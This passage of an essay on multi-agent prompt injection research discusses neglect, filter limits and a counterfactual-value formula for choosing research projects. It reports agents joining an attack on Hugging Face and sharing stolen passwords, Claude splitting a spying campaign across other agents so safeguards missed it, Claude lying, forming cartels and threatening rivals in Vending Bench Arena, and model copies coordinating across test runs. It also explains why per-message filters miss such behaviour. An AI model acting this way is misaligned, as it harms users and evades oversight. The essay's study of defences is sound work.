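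These details are good evidence that the agents influenced each other, but they don't show how strongly. Will Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have attracted agents that were misbehaving anyway and given them an excuse and better tools. Hundreds of agents used it without joining the attack. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and used models with weaker refusals, so the episode is a poor guide to what agents in an ordinary product would do.

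OpenAI believes the failure happened partly because it trained agents to assist a coordinating agent, which made them too willing to defer to others. Vendors will want to keep this skill because it is commercially useful, so if OpenAI is right, they have a reason to find out how to teach it without making agents too deferential.

### Why injection filters may not help

An injection filter looks for text that tells an agent to do something its user didn't ask for. A scout agent's false report that "the coast road is clear" contains no such text, and a filter can't tell that it is a lie without knowing about the road. Some defences, such as part of Meta's LlamaFirewall, check instead whether the agent is still working on the user's task. A deceived agent is still working on that task when it takes the wrong road, because it is trying to get its user to the destination quickly and is relying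 on the wrong scout's report.

Conformity is even harder for a filter to detect, because the agent may be reacting to what others do rather than to anything they have told it. At Hugging Face, a good filter might have caught some messages, such as those that shared stolen passwords. It would have had more trouble catching an agent's own conclusion that an attack must be acceptable because others had joined in.

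According to Will Anderson's account of a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group had Claude break the campaign into innocent-looking tasks and give them to other Claude agents, which carried them out. Anthropic's safeguards missed the pattern because no single task revealed it. Those safeguards were meant to catch criminal customers, not injections, but a filter that reads one message at a time would have the same difficulty detecting a group of agents misbehaving together.

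David C's rule, that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, also does little in a team of agents with the same privileges. Hard limits on actions still help, because an agent that is blocked from deleting files can't delete them, whether it has read an injection, believed a lie or copied another agent. But such limits can't control which of two permitted routes an agent takes, or which of two job candidates it recommends.

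These conclusions follow from how filters work, but the experiments above didn't test any filters against lying scouts or conformist groups. Such a test would take fairly little effort and might show that filters catch more than expected, perhaps because deceptive agents reveal their deception in other parts of their messages.

Anthropic suggests looking at how people handle manipulation. Courts discount what interested witnesses say but will still hear a lone witness, and traders with a record of cheating lose business. These institutions work without making anyone better at detecting lies. Agents have no equivalent, since they start with no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember them. A vendor could build a reputation system for its own agents, but one that covered everyone's agents would need competitors to share records, and commercial incentives rarely produce that kind of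 cooperation.

### Whether companies neglect the problem

The claim that companies underinvest here goes back at least to 2024. Delaney and colleagues classified none of the 80 company papers they reviewed as multi-agent safety, which covers risks from interactions between AI systems. They also named it as one of three areas that might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists or academics. When a single system fails, everyone knows who made it. When interactions between several systems cause a failure, it may be unclear who is to blame, so no company's reputation suffers much, and governments find such failures hard to regulate. In terms of the four questions about incentives, people can't trace the harm to one vendor, and one vendor often can't fix the problem alone.

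Specialists also thought the area important. In the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues, they ranked every multi-agent research area in the top 30, and defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections 51st. The survey's summary lists measuring, overseeing and monitoring groups of agents among the areas that get too little money relative to their risk. Will Anderson says system cards still contain hardly any tests of groups of agents. Apart from some basic tests in the Opus 5 card, he knows of only Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

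None of this evidence measures spending. The survey didn't ask about existing funding, and only three or four people rated each of its two top-ranked areas. Will Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on interacting AI systems, so he has some interest in the field looking neglected, although anyone can check his count of system cards. Multi-agent safety also covers much more than manipulation, including self-driving cars that fail to cooperate and trading programs that crash a market, so a gap in the whole category needn't mean a gap in research on agents that deceive each other.

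Delaney and colleagues warned that their count was too low. Their search missed Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among agents that Google DeepMind had published. Google DeepMind also had a team working on game theory and groups of agents, and senior people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation. Delaney and colleagues also noted that companies have a commercial motive to work on cooperation, because it will be valuable for agents to work together well as companies deploy more of them.

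That motive now looks stronger than it did in 2024. In August 2026 Anthropic published the experiments with lying scouts, colluding sellers and feuding programmers, and its staff and fellows published the work on mind viruses. Anthropic also had teams of up to 80 agents build computer games, all of which were bad. Two older models often produced work that clashed with other agents' work and never made it into the game, while two newer ones avoided clashes mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of its work accepted. A company that wants to sell teams of agents has an obvious reason to fix these problems, and agents that can't judge what other agents tell them are unlikely to work well in teams.

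Anthropic has also tried to train models to resist hostile agents. In Vending Bench Arena, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. According to Will Anderson, Anthropic blamed the resistance training together with some training on running a business, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out for Opus 4.8. Because both were left out together, this doesn't show how much each contributed. A vendor did fund work on this problem, but dropped the training for at least one model because it made the agent worse in other ways. This suggests that the problem is hard more than neglected.

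The 2024 prediction has partly failed. Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies to gain much more reason to do this research, but within two years at least one leading company was doing a good deal of it. Their argument about blame may still be right, because recent events have hardly tested it. Everyone knew whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's feuding programming agents were copies of a single Claude model. When all the agents involved belong to one company, that company gets the blame and can study the problem by itself.

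The argument applies better when agents from different companies meet, such as when one person's shopping agent bargains with a shop's sales agent. If the shopping agent believes a lie and overpays, its maker can blame the shop, the shop can blame whoever supplied its agent, and the customer may never find out. Anthropic acknowledges that real-world agents probably won't all be Claudes, and expects them to behave less alike than the ones it tested. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried models from several companies and found large differences in how easily they adopted an idea. Outside researchers who can buy access to every company's models are well placed to study mixed groups, and a vendor has less to gain from studying a competitor's agent.

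Some philanthropic money is already going to this kind of work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Security* invites proposals on weaknesses that groups of agents have and single agents don't, on ways that several AI systems together can get around safeguards designed for one, and on how well cooperation survives when an attacker adds a few malicious agents. The foundation says it is unlikely to support projects that have significant commercial value or that companies would probably do anyway. It in effect holds that outsiders should work only on what vendors leave out, and it evidently believes parts of multi-agent security qualify.

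Neither the foundation's call for proposals nor Anthropic's publications give amounts, so they can't show how spending on multi-agent security compares with spending on ordinary injection defence. Governments are involved at least as testers. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that copies of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. The summary of the 2025 survey recommended that the US Congress and agencies such as the National Science Foundation pay directly for the most promising areas, but this doesn't show that they did.

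Some of these problems are therefore more neglected than others. Vendors will probably deal with self-copying injections through their ordinary defences, and a one-paragraph warning currently stops most ideas that spread by persuasion. Vendors also have a growing commercial reason to make their own teams of agents reliable. Lies between agents from different companies, collusion at customers' expense and tests of mixed groups of agents look much more neglected. Very few researchers were working on these in 2024, but Anthropic's output in August 2026 suggests that such gaps can start to close within a couple of years.

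## How to estimate whether a researcher's work would have been done anyway

A researcher choosing a project needs to estimate how much sooner she would get the result than someone else would, how much of it people would use, and what else she could do with her time. Checking whether anyone is working on the problem now is not enough, because vendors may later fill the gaps they leave today.

### A simple model

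These estimates fit into one formula:

net value = h × T × u × (1 − c) − A

- h is the harm that the result would prevent each month if everyone who could benefit from it used it fully.
- T is the number of months by which her work makes the result available earlier.
- u is the share of that benefit that people actually get, since vendors may adopt a result late, in part or not at all.
- c is the share lost to crowding out, when vendors spend less because an outsider has done some of the work.
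- A is the value of her next-best project, in the same units of harm prevented.

All the numbers in this table are invented, and A is 5 throughout.

| Project | h | T | u | c | Benefit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defence that vendors would find in three months | 10 | 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.5 | −3.5 |
| The same defence, if vendors needed ten months | 10 | 10 | 0.05 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| A test suite for agent-to-agent manipulation | 4 | 24 | 0.10 | 0 | 9.6 | +4.6 |
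| The same test suite with crowding out | 4 | 24 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| A published attack that makes vendors spend more | 10 | 6 | 0.05 | −1 | 6.0 | +1.0 |

If fully used, the defence would prevent two and a half times as much harm per month as the test suite. But it is still the worse project, because vendors would have had it three months later anyway. The defence breaks even only if it arrives ten months before vendors would have had it, or if people get about 17% of its possible benefit, compared with about 5% for the test suite.

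Anyone who fully accepts that vendors cut their own spending to match outside work should set c close to 1. The benefit then almost disappears, however large h and T are. But c is negative when a published attack makes vendors spend more than they had planned. In the last row, this extra spending doubles the benefit, and without it the attack paper would have a net value of −2.

A researcher who discounts a prompt injection project for the work vendors would have done anyway has to discount her alternative project in the same way. Interpretability research, for example, also has company teams working on it and may also go unused. These discounts are easy to forget, and a comparison without them will nearly always favour the alternative.

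Nobody can measure these terms precisely. Even h is hard to estimate, although more is known about attacks than about losses. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, about one in 100,000. It also cites Google's finding that malicious ones rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither figure measures how many agents obeyed or how much their users lost. The formula is most useful for working out what someone would have to believe for a project to be worthwhile.

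### What happens when one person takes a job

Effective altruists first discussed replaceability as a question about jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Just what is making a difference* imagines someone who, after a car crash, pushes the paramedics aside to treat his injured mother himself. He saves her life but damages her spine, and she would have recovered fully if he had let them work. The post argues that conventional ethical careers are so competitive that the next applicant would usually do almost as well, so most people make "almost zero" difference by taking such a job. MacAskill's *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (2014) uses replaceability as one of four reasons to compare a career in charity with earning a high salary and donating much of it.

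80,000 Hours later abandoned the strong version of this claim. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it pointed out that an employer that loses its first choice may not fill the job at all, or may have to hire someone much worse. Even if half of a person's apparent impact would have happened anyway, the other half can still be large. The organisation apologised for sometimes presenting a misleadingly simple view, which it feared had put people off valuable jobs, including some at 80,000 Hours.

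A related objection is that hiring one person rarely displaces exactly one other. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, noted that the displaced applicant takes another job, which displaces someone else, and so on. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* used supply and demand to estimate how many extra jobs result when one more person enters a field.

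Suppose that when pay falls by a dollar, employers create D extra jobs and S workers leave for other fields. A newcomer pushes pay down slightly, until the new jobs and departures make room for her. The field then grows by D/(D + S) of a job. If employers and workers respond equally, it grows by half a job. If the number of places is fixed, as in some medical training, D is zero and the field doesn't grow. A specialised employer that can't find enough suitable people may grow by nearly one person. In a comment on Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Todd put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8 of a job.

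Kuhn's own example was Jane Street, a trading firm that he said hires everyone who is good enough, so a new employee takes nobody else's place. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that firms can raise their standards as more good people enter the industry, so a new employee may still displace someone later. That seems right for a large industry, but it applies less to a small safety organisation that has had the same vacancy open for a year.

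The displaced applicant's next job also matters. Suppose an organisation hires someone to build the test suite in the table, and there is an even chance that a rejected applicant would have built the same suite just as quickly. The expected benefit falls from 9.6 to 4.8, slightly less than A. If the rejected applicant does other work worth 5, that adds 2.5 on average, and the net value is +2.3. If her other work has no value, the net value is −0.2.

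*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* optimistically assumes that the runner-up for a job will do good elsewhere. *Replaceability with differing priorities* warns that someone who takes a job that would have been filled anyway may mostly advance the priorities of the people she displaces. In prompt injection research, the runner-up for a job at a safety organisation may well take another safety job, while the runner-up at a security company may have no interest in catastrophic risk.

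These arguments about hiring weaken the case for replaceability more for jobs than for research results. A second nurse treats more patients, but a second team that discovers the same defence adds little beyond confirming that it works. A researcher could therefore be very hard to replace as an employee and still spend a year on something that another team publishes first.

### How crowded academic defence research is

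If several teams are looking for the same result, T depends on how many there are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one team working alone would take 36 months on average, and that each team has the same independent chance of success every month. With twelve teams, the first success would then come after three months on average, which is the figure in the first row of the table. Real teams read each other's papers, which could make them faster, but they may also all get stuck on the same idea.

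There are certainly more than twelve teams. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) selected 41 papers on injection defences that appeared by 20 October 2025. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) covers agent security more broadly and includes 31 papers from 2025 and 22 from the first four months of 2026, a rate of 66 a year. However, recent preprints were exempt from the survey's minimum number of citations, which makes the growth look faster than it was.

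*SPILLWAY* (2026), a new defence against prompt injection, cites at least a dozen others, including two with nearly identical names, Agent-Sentry and AgentSentry. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) addresses a narrower problem, in which an agent uses the correct tool but with details an attacker has changed. When researchers are already working on problems this specific, a newcomer with a general defence probably has plenty of competition.

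Two university projects are examples of such competition. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) present RETA, which trains an agent to reason about whether each action follows from the user's request. They used a second model to write the training attacks and rewarded it both for succeeding and for trying new strategies. In tests with six adaptive attacks, the average attack success rate was 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on another.

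Those are good results, but they come from small open models and few tests. Adaptive attacks are expensive to run, so He and colleagues tested them on 40 cases instead of the 420 used for fixed attacks. If each of the six attacks ran on all 40 cases, the averages correspond to seven and nine successes, each out of 240 attempts. A vendor could test the same idea on a much larger model with thousands of cases, and might already have done so privately.

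*AGENTANTIBODY* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses harmful actions that fit the user's request but that this particular user would reject, such as sending an internal report to someone outside the company. The system learns from the user's corrections and stores general descriptions of attacks. The overall attack success rate fell from 35.0% after five attacks to 6.1% after 80. T may be longer here because few other defences learn from one task to the next. But a vendor sees far more corrections from its users than any university does, so it could catch up quickly if it tried.

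Some evidence suggests that defence is less crowded than attack across AI security, but that wouldn't make defence against prompt injection neglected. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Zhang thinks researchers have more incentive to publish attacks, because an attack paper needs to show only one failure, while reviewers expect a defence to work against every attacker. But the 16 reviews cover many other topics, including speech and facial recognition, and they underrepresent recent work. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) reviews 50 papers on the security of agents, of which 12 are on defences and 11 on attacks.

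The same 50 papers include only three audits and two papers on running agents securely in practice, so these topics look less crowded. Independent tests of other people's defences also seem scarce. Narisetty and colleagues complain that surveys list defences without running the same adaptive test on them, although they mention one recent benchmark, AgentDyn, whose developers retested three well-known defences.

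However, not all work on measurement is neglected. Damianakis and Psounis found more than 20 public datasets of injections and compared 44 earlier classification schemes with their own, so the field has little need for another scheme. They also found that common benchmarks leave out some techniques that adaptive attackers favour. A researcher who fills one of those gaps is less likely to repeat someone else's work than one who releases another general dataset.

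T is limited for agent-to-agent research too. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) already extends a defence designed for single agents to injections that pass between agents, so the 24 months in the worked example may be too long.

### How quickly vendors use outside results

If a vendor takes d months to adopt an outside result and would have had its own version in T months, its customers gain only T − d months of protection. The term u has to allow for this delay. If the delay is four months, a defence that arrives three months early doesn't benefit users, while a test suite that arrives 24 months early keeps five-sixths of its benefit.

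The evidence on these delays comes from a handful of cases, which vary widely. Superhuman acted on PromptArmor's report within three days, while Microsoft still had no complete fix for the Copilot attack after 144 days. Anthropic reported results on Gray Swan's ART benchmark about four months after researchers published it.

Vendors apparently respond fastest to a report about one flaw that they can switch off. They may take months to start using a new test, and much longer to fix a general weakness. Long delays are hard to interpret. If the vendor was ignoring the problem, outside research on a fix could have a large T, but if nobody knew how to fix it, a researcher might work for years without producing anything the vendor could adopt.

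Outsiders rarely find out whether a vendor has adopted a published defence. Zhang notes that companies have little reason to describe their protections publicly, so a defence may be widely used without its inventors knowing. One visible case is SecAlign, an academic method for training models to ignore injections, which led to Meta SecAlign, a model anyone can download. That is better evidence of influence than a citation, but it doesn't show that the method protects a commercial agent.

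A researcher can reduce this uncertainty before starting by asking a vendor's security team, or the maintainers of an open-source agent, whether they would use the result and what it would have to do. A refusal or a vague answer is a good reason to lower u.

### Automation of attacks and research

Automated attackers, such as those from OpenAI, Gray Swan, and Ma and colleagues, can reduce T further. If a researcher spends three months looking by hand for new wordings of a familiar attack, a program will probably have found them first.

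The amount of published work on automated attacks is harder to interpret. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) counts 376 publications in 2022, 2,043 in 2024 and 1,352 in 2025. The fall in 2025 doesn't necessarily mean that interest declined. The search terms were also broad and included "hate speech detection", so many of these papers probably have little to do with prompt injection.

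AI systems also help with other parts of the research. Weng and colleagues had AI assistants draft and vary cases for their benchmark, and people checked every case. Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to label thousands of attacks, with human checks. Both tasks would once have taken much of a research assistant's time.

Automated searches still tend to repeat themselves. He et al. had to reward variety because an attacker rewarded only for success can keep using one trick that works. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 possible attacks 50 tokens long. No program can try more than a tiny fraction of these, and one that makes small changes to known attacks stays close to what people have already found. Deciding what to test therefore looks harder to automate than finding more examples of a known weakness. This is a judgement about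 current methods and could be wrong within a few years.

Automation also affects the researcher's alternatives. If it halved T for the agent-to-agent test suite, the suite's net value would fall from +4.6 to −0.2. But it might also halve the value of her next-best project, because someone else would finish that sooner too. A would then be 2.5, and the suite's net value would be +2.3. Automation matters to her choice mainly when it affects the injection project more than the alternative, as it probably does for attack searches.

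### How the estimate differs between researchers

The same project can be worthwhile for one person and a waste of time for another. The table gives rough generalisations, with many exceptions.

| Researcher | Access to models | Freedom to publish | Funding | Skills that transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor employee | Can retrain the company's own models | Limited by the employer | Strong while the work helps sales | Large-scale training and product security |
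| Academic | Mostly open models and paid access to others | Usually high | Grants, often with long waits | Experimental design and building public tests |
| Government evaluator | Sometimes unreleased models and private attacks | Limited by secrecy and agreements with vendors | Depends on political support | Independent testing and advising policymakers |
| Newcomer | Open models and cheap commercial ones | High, but with a small audience | Scarce and short-term | Depends heavily on the first project |

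A vendor employee has by far the best chance of seeing her work used. If u for the defence in the first example were 0.5 instead of 0.05, its benefit would be 15 and its net value +10, assuming the company would otherwise have taken three more months. If a colleague would have done the same work one month later, the net value would be zero. The net value therefore depends heavily on whether the company could have filled her job. Her work may also protect only her employer's customers, which lowers h unless she can persuade the company to publish it.

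An academic can publish results that every vendor and small deployer can use, but Zhang argues that universities are better placed to demonstrate a weakness than to maintain a protection that works in practice. This favours attacks on popular defences and common tests, for which c may be negative. Academics also need publications, and where they publish affects which topics help their careers. In Zhang's data, security conferences published 2.1 attack papers for every defence paper, while leading machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS published slightly more defence papers than attack papers. A good defence paper may therefore find a better audience at a machine learning conference.

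A government evaluator may be able to test systems that academics can't, and may see attacks that stay private, as the British and American institutes did after Gray Swan's contest. An evaluator who reports a flaw directly to the vendor could achieve a high u without publishing anything, but other companies may not learn from the finding.

*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* suggests that a machine learning expert willing to work in government will probably find a job that could otherwise have gone unfilled. If so, her T could be long even for routine tests. If the job had several qualified applicants, she can still do good by suggesting work that her colleagues hadn't thought of. The post mentions doing this in a civil service team, where people with the same values may still know different things.

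For a newcomer, A is often small, because nobody is waiting for him to lead a major project. If A were 1 instead of 5, working on the defence that vendors would find in three months would have a net value of +0.5. But a newcomer may take six months longer than an experienced team. The vendors would then finish first, T would be zero, and only what he learned could justify the project.

A 2015 80,000 Hours post recommended considering career capital (skills, contacts and reputation that help later), personal fit and the quality of the organisation, because these are easier to judge than replaceability. The formula leaves out career capital, so a newcomer should add the value of what they would learn from the injection project, and include what they would learn from the alternative in the alternative's value, A. Learning to build realistic agent tasks and adaptive attacks would also prepare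 them to test monitoring systems or groups of agents, whereas knowing the quirks of one detector will be of little use once vendors replace it.
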